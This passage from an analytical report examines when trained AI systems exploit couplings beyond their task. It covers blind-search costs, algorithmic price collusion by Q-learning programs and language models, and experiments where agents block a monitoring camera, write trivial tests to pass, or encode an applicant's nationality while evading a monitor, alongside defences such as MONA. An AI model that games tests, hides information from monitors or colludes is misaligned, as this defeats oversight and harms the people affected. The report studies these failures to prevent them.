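The theorem doesn't cover most of the systems known to have crossed a boundary. Layzell's circuits, the tic-tac-toe network and the StarCraft soldiers were each trained on a single score and took no instructions. The theorem doesn't show that they lack a model, but it gives no reason to think they have one.

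A defender could object that one long task contains many smaller ones. The hide-and-seek seekers had to move boxes, use ramps and chase hiders. If they could have done each on request, along with many other tasks, the theorem might apply to them. But training rewarded only the combination that kept hiders in view, and a seeker could learn that combination without learning to do anything else with a box. Wentworth's theorem fits this objection better, because it requires only that the system meet varied problems.

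### A model that the system never consults

An agent may not use a model even when an investigator can recover one from its choices. For example, someone could use trial and error, without making any predictions, to fill in a table that lists the best action for every goal in every situation. The table would have no entry for the probability that the door opens, yet an investigator could use it to answer the red and green questions and find the switch at 3, just as with the robot. The pattern of the entries contains the information, much as a shark's shape contains information about water.

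Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. In this report's terms, their result shows an implicit model but not an explicit one. To show that an agent consults a model, researchers usually find the part of its internal state that seems to represent some feature of the world, alter it, and check whether the agent then acts as if that feature had changed. They have done this with some language models. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly to the change is close to assuming that it already has a causal model.

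Conversely, failing to recover a model from an agent's behavior does not show that the agent lacks one. The agent might consult a good explicit model but plan so badly that its choices reveal little about what it knows.

An agent that consults its model can pursue goals it wasn't trained on, including goals that depend on a coupling between domains that it has never exploited. The table doesn't allow this, even if someone could calculate the right action from its other entries.

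### Which meaning the premises need

If "represent" means that an observer can attribute suitable beliefs to a system, the first premise is true of all reliably successful systems, but the second is false, as the doorstop shows. The second premise is most plausible if a representation has to predict the environment accurately. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. But they have established the first premise in this sense only for agents that are competent at many goals with several steps, while the argument is about systems that train for one narrow task.

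The most reasonable meaning for a narrow system lies between these two. A system that exploits a coupling must contain the information that the simplest successful behavior requires, and an observer who knows how the system was selected can learn something from that behavior. Under this meaning, the first premise is true, but almost by definition. Whether the second premise is true depends on the coupling. It is false for the straight rows and true for the message to the engineer.

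The third premise fails for general agents that developers train on enough varied, multi-step goals. Such an agent will have to learn an accurate model of the more common transitions among the states those goals involve, however many resources this takes, and the training makes the model worth learning. The resources a world model requires are therefore no reason to expect the agent to stay inside its domain.

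## How many trials blind search needs, and what a model saves

The second premise, that a representation takes a lot of resources, leaves out the resources needed to do without one. A system with no model of a coupling has to find it by trial and error, which can take a few hundred trials or more than any search could ever run, depending on the coupling.

### Chains of steps

Suppose that exploiting a coupling takes three steps, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of turning up in any trial. If the score improves only when all three are present, a trial succeeds with probability (1/100)³, so a blind search needs about a million trials on average. If the score improves after each step and the search keeps what it has gained, it needs about 100 trials per step, or 300 altogether. Clicking dials helped Simon's thief in the same way, and Thompson's search failed with a pass-or-fail measure because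 that measure didn't reward partial progress.

Both figures assume the steps are independent and their chances never change. The figure of 300 also assumes the steps must come in order and the search keeps each one it finds. If they can come in any order, the search looks for all three at once and needs only about 183 trials. The figure of a million assumes a step disappears immediately unless it improves the score. In practice, a harmless change may survive for a while by luck. If each step lasted ten more trials without improving the score, the search would need about 12,000.

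The total depends mostly on the longest stretch without a reward. If the score improves after the second and third steps but not after the first, the search needs about 10,100 trials, all but 100 of them to find the first two steps together. Five steps with no reward until the end would need ten billion trials. At Thompson's pace of five seconds per trial, those would take about 1,600 years, while 300 trials would take 25 minutes.

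### Weak effects and rare ones

A coupling that takes only one step can still be hard to find if it barely affects the score. Let ε be the average gain from exploiting it, and let σ be the standard deviation of the score from one trial to the next. To compare two variants, a search can run each one n times and subtract one average from the other. The result has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Suppose the search should notice a real gain four times out of five and mistake noise for a difference only one time in twenty. The gain then has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

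n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/ε² ≈ 16σ²/ε²

trials per variant. That is 1,600 trials if the gain is a tenth of the noise, and 160,000 if it is a hundredth. Comparing two variants takes twice as many, and 320,000 is more than the 250,000 evaluations in Thompson's whole experiment.

The formula assumes that the noise is independent from trial to trial and equally large for both variants. If the noise comes from room temperature, a thousand more trials on the same afternoon will add little information.

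A search can also make progress without being this certain. If it tries each variant once and keeps the one that scores better, it chooses correctly 52.8% of the time when the gain is a tenth of the noise, and 50.3% of the time when the gain is a hundredth. Even a slight bias adds up over a great many choices. One set of trials can also test many features at once if they vary independently. The chip company's program can use the same marks to learn about both straight rows and wire lengths. A system that trains on hundreds of millions of examples may therefore pick up couplings that are far too weak for a search like Thompson's to find.

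A search that responds to single events can find a rare but strong coupling in far fewer trials than a weak one with the same average effect. Suppose a coupling adds ten standard deviations to the score, but only in one trial out of a thousand. Its average contribution is a hundredth of a standard deviation, the same as that of the weaker coupling above. About 3,000 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a jump of ten standard deviations is too large to mistake for noise. A search that only compares averages still needs more than 160,000 trials, about fifty times as many.

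Whether blind search can repeat its first success depends on why the event is rare. The search may seldom try the action that triggers the event, such as printing the character that makes a chess program overwrite its results file. After finding that action, the search can repeat it and benefit every time, as the tic-tac-toe player did with its distant move. But if the event depends on rare outside conditions, such as a heavy door that is open for one hour in a thousand, repeating the action usually gains nothing. A genetic algorithm might keep the lucky variant for one generation, but the variant would have a 99.9% chance of an ordinary score in the next. A model of when the door opens would help here, because the system could wait until then.

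### What a model saves

A model reduces the number of trials by making each one more likely to succeed, and it doesn't have to be very good. Suppose rough knowledge of the mechanism raises the chance of getting each of the three steps right from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. A trial then has a 1 in 8 chance of full success, so the search needs about eight trials instead of a million, even with no reward until the end.

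A model can also replace intermediate rewards, because a planner can use it to recognize a first step as progress before the score changes. Like vision and thought in Campbell's theory, a model lets a planner reject a bad plan without carrying it out.

Models help less with weak effects. To predict a gain one hundredth the size of the noise, a model's error must be smaller than that gain, and reaching that accuracy may take as many trials as testing the variants directly. An engineer may already know the relevant physics, but that knowledge came from trials other people ran.

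These figures limit the third premise, that narrow training does not make a model worth learning. If a model takes 10,000 trials to learn, it isn't worth learning for the chain with a reward at every step, which blind search finds in 300 trials, but it is well worth learning for the long chain, which would otherwise take a million. The premise is therefore most plausible for the couplings that blind search can exploit without a model. For the long chain, narrow training may produce neither the model nor the crossing between domains, because training does not reinforce a half-learned model that doesn't yet improve the score.

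Besides long chains without rewards, blind search can't replace a model in two situations. One is an action that the system can take only once. A habit from earlier, similar situations may happen to work, but trial and error can't improve it without a second trial. The other is a search in which some errors are irreversible. If each trial has a 1% chance of ending the search for good, the chance of surviving 300 trials is about 5%. Natural selection avoids this problem because a fatal error kills one organism and leaves the rest of the population, and training in a simulator avoids it because the simulator can be restarted.

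All of these difficulties would apply to the chip program's message to an engineer, but none apply to straight rows. For instance, an engineer who noticed a garbled attempt might inspect the marking software and remove the opportunity.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Experiments on pricing software provide measured learning times to compare with these calculations. In a standard economic model, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make and repeatedly set their prices. Competition leads to a price of about 1.47, while a single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. Each seller can win customers by undercutting the other, so a high price pays off only if it keeps the other seller's future prices high. The coupling is between one program's price and the other's later behavior. The designers included the rival's prices in what each program observes, so exploiting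 this coupling isn't boundary-crossing, but the experiments do show how long learners take with and without prior knowledge.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs compete in this market. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices. With 225 possible pairs, it had to learn 3,375 values of Q(s, a). It had no information about demand or about how its rival chose prices. At first it chose at random, and its chance of doing so in period t fell as e^(−βt), where β is a small constant. The researchers measured the profit gain

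Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit under competition and π_M the profit under monopoly. Across all their settings for the learning rate and β, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%.

When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too. In most cases, both returned to high prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost money as a result. The programs influenced each other's prices without explicitly modeling each other, although an observer could infer an implicit model from their tables.

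Learning was slow, however. At mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down, and the averages for other settings ranged from about 400,000 to several million. If sellers changed prices every five minutes, 850,000 periods would take about eight years.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same market for only 300 periods. They did 21 runs of GPT-4 with each of two sets of instructions and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, and one led to profits close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average and earned a profit of 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. That is a Δ of 43%, well below what the Q-learning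 programs eventually reached.

### Why 850,000 and 300 are not comparable

Neither 850,000 nor 300 periods measures how long a learner needs to discover high prices, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that a language model learns about 2,800 times as fast. Fish and colleagues chose 300 periods in advance. The 850,000 includes a final 100,000 periods in which the programs' strategies had to stay unchanged, and it depends heavily on how long Calvano and colleagues kept the programs experimenting. With β = 0.00001, the middle of their range, a program still chooses at random 99.7% of the time in period 300. In period 100,000 the formula gives 37%. (Their paper gives 14% for that period, which the formula reaches only after about 200,000 periods.) Calvano and colleagues also point out that profits began to rise long before the programs settled.

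The learners also started with different information. The language models received their costs, a maximum price and data from the last 100 periods, while the Q-learning programs received data from only the last period. The language models could also write plans for their next turn. But the Q-learning programs could choose only prices from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level, so their designers had already excluded most of the bad choices.

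Most importantly, language models have already had a great deal of training. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the training text includes textbook discussions of competition between a few sellers. Before showing GPT-4 any market data, Fish and colleagues asked it whether charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. It answered yes in all 40 trials, 20 with each set of instructions. A Q-learning program has to discover this one price at a time. The 300 periods were enough because the model already had such knowledge, and they don't count the training that provided it.

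The language model reduces the number of trials needed in the market, but not the computing time. Calvano and colleagues needed a few seconds of processor time for each session, whereas Keppo and colleagues used more than 2,000 hours of computing for their experiments with language models. The saving in trials still matters more to a shop that cannot run experiments for eight years or absorb the losses they would bring.

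### Did the Q-learning programs discover anything?

Critics have questioned whether the high prices in the first experiment were a discovery. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, studied a version with only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. Before the programs can learn to keep prices high, both have to find that the high price works when both charged it in the previous period. Most pairs first get into that position only when both programs try the high price at random in the same period. In one of the paper's experiments, the chance of this was about 1 in 47 in period 12,308, the earliest point at which the most robust high-price strategy could last. By period 40,000 it had fallen to about 1 in 12,000, because the programs were experimenting less.

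A program that tries the high price on its own loses money and learns to avoid it. Several lucky events therefore often have to happen close together, as in a chain of steps without intermediate rewards. When den Boer and colleagues shortened the period of experimentation by making it fade a hundred times faster, the share of runs that ended in strategies of reward and punishment fell from 46% to 1%.

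They also found that many runs ended with high prices but without such strategies, and that the pattern of price cuts and recoveries could arise in other ways. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can find collusive strategies only on "timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". The programs' objective supports this, because it weighted profit in each period at 95% of profit in the period before. Profit 100 periods away therefore counted for about 0.6% of its face value, and profit 850,000 periods away for practically nothing.

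Another explanation for the high prices is that learning stops too early. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that, in a class of pricing games, Q-learning programs with no memory of past prices end up at competitive prices if they keep experimenting at a low rate. But when the programs weight future profits heavily, this takes so long that an ordinary simulation ends first. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) similarly finds that prices lock in once experimentation ends, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which programs that experimented enough did not collude.

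This explanation probably does not account for everything in the original experiment. Calvano and colleagues also tested programs without memory, and these made only modest extra profits. The programs with memory responded to price cuts in ways that made the cuts unprofitable, which would be a surprising result of unfinished learning. Still, the criticism casts doubt on whether a blind search needs 850,000 periods to find a good strategy. Some runs may have found one much earlier, and others never did.

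The programs also learned strategies specific to their partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had trained separately, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Language models can also depend on their partners. Keppo and colleagues found that two patient language models raised prices 22% above the competitive level, but only 10% if one of them was short-sighted and 7% if one had less data about the other's past prices. Whatever a language model knew about price wars, it did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 periods when paired with a Q-learning program, which did not respond to its signals.

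### A closer comparison

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, provide a better test of what a model saves, because they ran learners with and without one for ten million periods in the same market, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Some learners used only their own profits. Others also used the rival's price and the known demand rule to calculate what every other price would have earned. That rule is a small explicit model, because it describes how prices lead to profits and the learner consults it after every period.

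Pairs of learners with this model settled at competitive prices within the first 10,000 periods. Pairs without it took a median of 600,000 periods, and some took several million. The median pair without the model therefore needed at least 60 times as many trials, and the exact ratio is unknown because the researchers measured progress in blocks of 10,000 periods. The learners also differed in other ways, so the model may not explain the whole difference. These learners mostly ended at low prices, so the result doesn't show how much a model would speed up the search for high prices.

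Bichler and colleagues also tested whether a language model's quick success depends on modeling its rival. They had a language model set a new mix of prices every 25 periods, based on summaries of its past results. In 2,000 periods against four kinds of slow learner, it earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit, mostly by slightly undercutting them. The researchers then wrote a simple rule to imitate it. The rule favors prices that have recently been profitable, mostly stays near its earlier choices and raises prices cautiously. It does not estimate what the rival will do, yet it matched the language model's final prices more closely than any other mechanism they tried.

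In a different set-up, where language models were given the rival's prices and set a new price every period, they often wrote about avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues tested whether such statements affected prices by going back to earlier points in their runs and replacing the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by about the same amount. The model's prices here seemed to depend on some expectation about its rival.

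The imitation rule suggests that much of the saving can come from simply treating prices as an ordered scale, so that a result at one price influences what the rule does at nearby ones. A Q-learning table updates one entry at a time and doesn't use the fact that neighboring prices earn similar profits. Storing that fact takes very little memory and requires no knowledge of the rival.

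## Which features of training hide or reveal a coupling

The number of trials matters only if exploiting a coupling changes the score used in training. Sometimes it doesn't, because the benefit arrives too late for training to credit the action that caused it, or never occurs in the training simulator. Two systems with the same task and scoring rule can therefore differ in whether they learn to use a coupling if their developers train them differently.

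A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks can raise its score by learning more about their tastes, but also by changing who its users are, for instance by showing articles that drive unpredictable people away. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study cases like this, in which an algorithm's behavior changes the data it will later receive. The coupling here is that current recommendations affect the future audience. Developers often ignore it by assuming that recommendations don't change who visits or what they like.

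### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve the score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and experience, the learner would come to perform the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behavior. For example, an image classifier would score better if it memorized the answers to its final test, so an incentive to memorize them is present. Developers hide it by keeping the test out of the training data.

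These definitions do not refer to models, so training can reveal an incentive to a learner that has no description of the coupling.

A learner may also fail to pursue an incentive that its training appears to reveal. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two agents competed in a series of auctions. Each agent had the higher spending limit in half of the auctions, so by taking turns they could have won them all at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including one in which an opening bid of 0.0001 signaled a high limit and 0.01 a low one. Their rewards rose when they coordinated, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers suspect a problem with the learning setup. The absence of a behavior is therefore weak evidence that training has hidden the incentive for it.

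### A guess that makes later targets easier

To get clearer evidence, Krueger and colleagues built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. A learner passes each test if it doesn't influence its own future, even though doing so could improve its score.

In the prediction test, the learner receives no inputs and guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Training reduces the squared error of the guesses. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is sσ², where s is 0 if the learner's previous guess for y₂ was above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. When s is 0, y₁ is exactly zero.

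A worse guess for y₂ now therefore makes the next y₁ easier to predict. The expected squared error of a guess g for y₂ is 1 + g², so guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error at this step but lowers the expected error at the next step by σ². If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an average total error of 2 per step, while one that always guesses just above 0.5 for y₂ has about 1.25. The learner has an incentive to guess above 0.5, but the gradient at each step reflects only that step's error, so it pulls the guess back toward zero.

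The game test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. In each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward is

r = (1 if it cooperated last round) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½.

Defecting gains half a point now but loses a whole point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −½. With the discount factor γ set to zero, training should credit each action only with the current reward, so the agent should always defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because cooperation increases reward only through its effect on the next round.

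### Selection on top of gradient training

With ordinary gradient training, learners passed both tests, and the unwanted behavior almost never appeared. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. This adds an outer loop of blind search around the gradient training. The scoring rule stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often failed. Failures were more common with larger populations (the sizes tested were 10, 100 and 1,000) and smaller T.

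In the prediction test, selection compares the learners' errors at the last step of each interval, and a learner whose guess for y₂ stays just above 0.5 has the lower average error. Gradient training would gradually correct the worse guess, but selection may copy that guess first.

In the game, selection after every round can eliminate defection, even though defecting always earns more in that round. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one of them starts to defect, it earns ½, and selection copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy earns ½, but the original defector earns −½. One round later, both defectors earn −½ while the cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts replacing the defectors and continues until none are left.

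Another outer loop, which used gradients to raise the total reward over the last T rounds, produced cooperation only when T was greater than one. A longer time scale is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, but it can't explain why population-based training produced cooperation even when T was one. The likely cause is that cooperation tends to correlate with high reward, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round.

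Q-learning can pick up this correlation without an outer loop. With γ at zero, its two Q-values are the average rewards for cooperating and defecting. When the average for defecting is higher, the agent switches to defecting and earns ½ once, then −½ in every round after that. This lowers the average for defecting until cooperating has the higher average again. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, with both averages near −0.07.

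These runs had an unusual start, which included an artificial memory of losing half a point by defecting. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect, so one in three is not a good estimate of how often Q-learning would fail elsewhere. Still, an agent that knew only two averages about the game, and had no model of its effect on its own future, kept up a behavior that was rewarded only in the next round.

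Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner occupies that copy next. Rotation reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary gradient training in both tests, and none of the Q-learning runs failed. The main exception was populations of ten with selection after every round, which still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

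Developers can create an outer loop without running an algorithm for it. A company that trains twenty recommenders and keeps the one with the best results after a month is selecting for effects over that month, even if each recommender learned only from immediate clicks. Choosing once from twenty is much weaker selection than choosing repeatedly from a thousand, so the effect would probably be smaller. But a company may repeat the choice with every new version of its product.

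### A recommender that changes its users

Krueger and colleagues also tested a setting closer to practice, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article at the top of the page increased their interest in articles of that type, and users were more likely to come back the more the article interested them. Each population had 20 recommenders, which were small neural networks that learned to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials in which an outer loop selected the most accurate recommenders every ten steps, and 20 matching trials without selection.

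With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more in total. In a typical run, a single type of user made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps. Some change would happen with any recommender because it was built into the simulation, so the evidence is the difference between runs with and without selection. Comparing recommenders of equal accuracy tested whether better predictions alone explained that difference. Below 60% accuracy, populations with selection changed their users less than populations without it, but above 60% they changed them more. Apparently a recommender has to predict fairly well before selection can favor its influence on users.

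Rotation didn't solve the problem here. It slowed learning in the trials without selection, and with selection it had no clear effect on how much the users changed. The copies of the service started with identical users, who then diverged, so predictions that were good in one copy could be bad in another. A company that rotated recommenders between countries would have a similar difficulty.

### What the evaluation loop contains

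The *evaluation loop* is everything that can physically or computationally affect the score by which training selects variants. A coupling outside the loop cannot influence what a system learns. Training in a simulator therefore hides every real coupling that the simulator leaves out, such as the one behind Layzell's radio circuits. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a modest safety benefit, since it gives an agent no incentive to exploit those parts of the real environment. Jakobi (1997) mentions the same effect as a drawback in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, because evolution in a simulator cannot use helpful features that the designer never thought of.

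A simulator also adds couplings of its own. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a level of the computer game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The network learned from 10,000 randomly played games to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then evolved a small controller inside this simulator, scoring it by how many time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

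In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving in the simulator that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. This doesn't happen in the real game. The simulator is an explicit model, but it contained no description of its own errors, which the controller found by blind search. Training with a model had therefore created a new coupling between the controller's movements and the model's errors.

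### Noise and changing conditions

Ha and Schmidhuber made these mistakes harder to exploit by adding randomness to the simulator's predictions. A "temperature" setting controlled the amount. For each setting, they evolved a controller in the simulator and tested it 100 times in the real game, with these average survival times:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
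|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the simulator had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. This left the controller with no task in the simulator, so the first row provides little evidence about its ability to find exploits. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps for the best controller. Finding the best temperature took trials in the real game, which a developer may want to avoid.

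Adding more noise to a simulator doesn't always make evolved behavior transfer better to a real robot. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in a simulator with no noise, with the amount they had measured on the real robot, or with twice that amount. They did five runs at each level for each of two tasks, and marked out of ten how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation. For avoiding obstacles, the average marks were 6.2 with no noise, 8.0 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For moving toward a lamp, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The marks were subjective and the groups were small, but realistic noise had the highest average in both tasks.

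Two of the failures help explain it. In the simulator without noise, one robot circled the room by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off course and hit objects on the side where its controller ignored the sensors. A light-seeking robot from the double-noise simulator had come to depend on the noise. When it faced the lamp, its two light sensors were barely lit, and only the extra noise pushed both readings high enough to drive it forward. Without the extra noise, the real robot jittered from side to side and hardly advanced.

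Jakobi concluded that noise at a constant level is itself a reliable feature that a search can exploit, and proposed changing conditions from one trial to the next. The designer roughly models the few interactions the task requires and randomizes everything else in the simulator at the start of each trial. A controller that relies on any of these random values will do well in some trials and badly in others, so selection favors controllers that ignore them. The designer also varies the modeled interactions slightly, so that controllers can tolerate errors in the model.

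In one experiment, a robot passed a lamp on one side of a corridor and had to turn toward that side at a T-junction. The simulator contained no junction. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. A real junction has an opening behind the robot at that point, but the simulator had a wall there, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. An evolved network then controlled a real robot in 60 trials, in corridors of three widths, and the robot turned the correct way every time. The 60 trials tested only one network, but a different robot also succeeded at a visual task with a controller evolved in a simulator of this kind. *Dropout's Dream Land (2021)* similarly trains a controller on many randomized variants of a learned simulator.

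Variation between trials hides a coupling only if nothing useful about it stays the same. If the chip company from the earlier example had a different set of three engineers mark each layout, its program could no longer learn one person's quirks. But if most engineers like straight rows, the program could still get better marks by straightening them. Too much variation can also prevent the search from finding any controller that works.

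### How far ahead training assigns credit

Some couplings pay off only after several steps, as when an early action disables a check on a later one. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, designed a training method to hide such incentives, called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it,

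r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

whereas MONA credits it only with the immediate reward plus an approval score,

r₁ + a₁.

The approval a₁ comes from an overseer, who judges whether the action seems likely to help later. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer considers sensible.

The researchers define an agent as having an incentive to control a variable if its action can influence its training reward through that variable. They prove that with ordinary reinforcement learning, these variables include every later state and reward, while with MONA they include only the state, reward and approval that immediately follow the action. An agent trained with MONA can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but not by preparing a trick for later.

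One experiment used a grid world where an agent earns one point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. Agents trained to look only one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended, while those with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. When the overseer's approval was noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but over a range of horizons they still solved it without blocking the camera.

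*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for neural networks in this grid world, using the original study's released data. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained using MONA with ideal approval never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath did not retrain the agents, so these figures are not an independent replication.

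A short horizon does not affect a trick that works in a single step. The chip program's straight rows earn better marks immediately, so MONA would leave that incentive in place. The tests by Krueger and colleagues also show that training with a one-step horizon can still produce longer-term behavior through selection or correlation. The MONA experiments didn't include population-based training, so it is unknown whether MONA would keep its advantage with such an outer loop.

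### Judging steps instead of outcomes

Developers sometimes try to prevent reward hacking by scoring each step of a system's work as well as the result. This is not enough if later rewards still count toward earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in two language-model tasks, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same scores for each step.

In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A separate model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its programs could easily pass. It scored higher in training than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

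In the other task, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided nearly all penalties but still scored higher than would be possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply. The score of the model trained with MONA did not change, and was about the best possible without using nationality.

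The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training with the monitor, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide the information. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality without naming it.

The overseer's approval must also be independent of outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The model in training soon learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed copy would use nationality, even though training optimized only one step ahead. A similar problem could arise if the overseer relied on a prediction market. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary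 without knowing why it would score well.

An approval score that ignores outcomes may be hard to produce. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid world with simple classifiers that had learned to recognize intended behavior and camera-blocking. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it performed the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. The agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original experiments, so they may have avoided the trick only because they had learned so little. MONA also rules out good strategies that no overseer understands in advance, such as a famous AlphaGo move that top players thought was a blunder until after the game. Because of this drawback, and because the systems of early 2025 posed limited risks, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for them.

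### Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behavior

Removing the incentive for a behavior only stops training from favoring it. The behavior may still occur by accident, or as a side effect of something training does favor. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show this with the simulated news service. They scored recommenders as if users' interests had never changed, which removed the incentive to change them. But users' interests can drift even when recommendations are random, and the researchers concluded that removing the incentive was not enough to make the system safe.

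MONA has the same limitation. An agent that looks only one step ahead may take the first step of a longer trick because that step happens to give a high reward by itself. The effect of the horizon is also inconsistent. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. They still expect accidental tricks to be much less dangerous than tricks that training has searched for, which is plausible when a trick needs many steps.

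Hiding an incentive can still be better than forbidding its effects. Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender with an incentive to keep users' preferences fixed would resist changes that come from good arguments or new evidence. One with no incentive either way would leave users free to change their minds.

The researchers in most of these experiments built the coupling in deliberately. The results therefore show which training methods tend to exploit a coupling, but not how often ordinary tasks contain one. Within that limit, the evidence for each feature is as follows:

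| Feature of training | Effect on the incentive | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling lies inside the evaluation loop | Necessary for training to reveal it; simulators omit real couplings and add their own | Strong: follows from how selection works, with examples from circuits and learned simulators |
| Outer loop of selection | Reveals effects on later scores, even if each learner is short-sighted | Strong in two simple tests, moderate in one simulated recommender |
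| Rotation between environments | Hides effects on a learner's own future if the environments stay alike | Good in the simple tests, but no clear benefit in the recommender |
| Constant noise | Hides some simulator flaws, but can itself become exploitable | Moderate: one game and 30 robot runs |
| Conditions that change between trials | Hides whatever varies, but not what stays the same | Moderate: successful transfer to two real robots |
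| Longer time horizon | Usually reveals tricks that take several steps; single-step tricks need no long horizon | Good in small environments, but with exceptions in theory |
| Judging steps | Hides such tricks only if later rewards don't count and approval ignores outcomes | Moderate: two language-model tasks; learned approval has had little testing |

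## Language models, where search starts with a world model

The argument about the effort of building a model assumes that a system starts with no knowledge of the world and must learn everything by training on its task. This was true of Thompson's circuits and the hide-and-seek agents, but not of language models. Developers first train these models to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and only later train them on particular tasks. When someone asks such a model to speed up a program, it can already write English, read code and explain what software tests usually check. It is much closer than a circuit to the general agents that must contain a model of the world, according to the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

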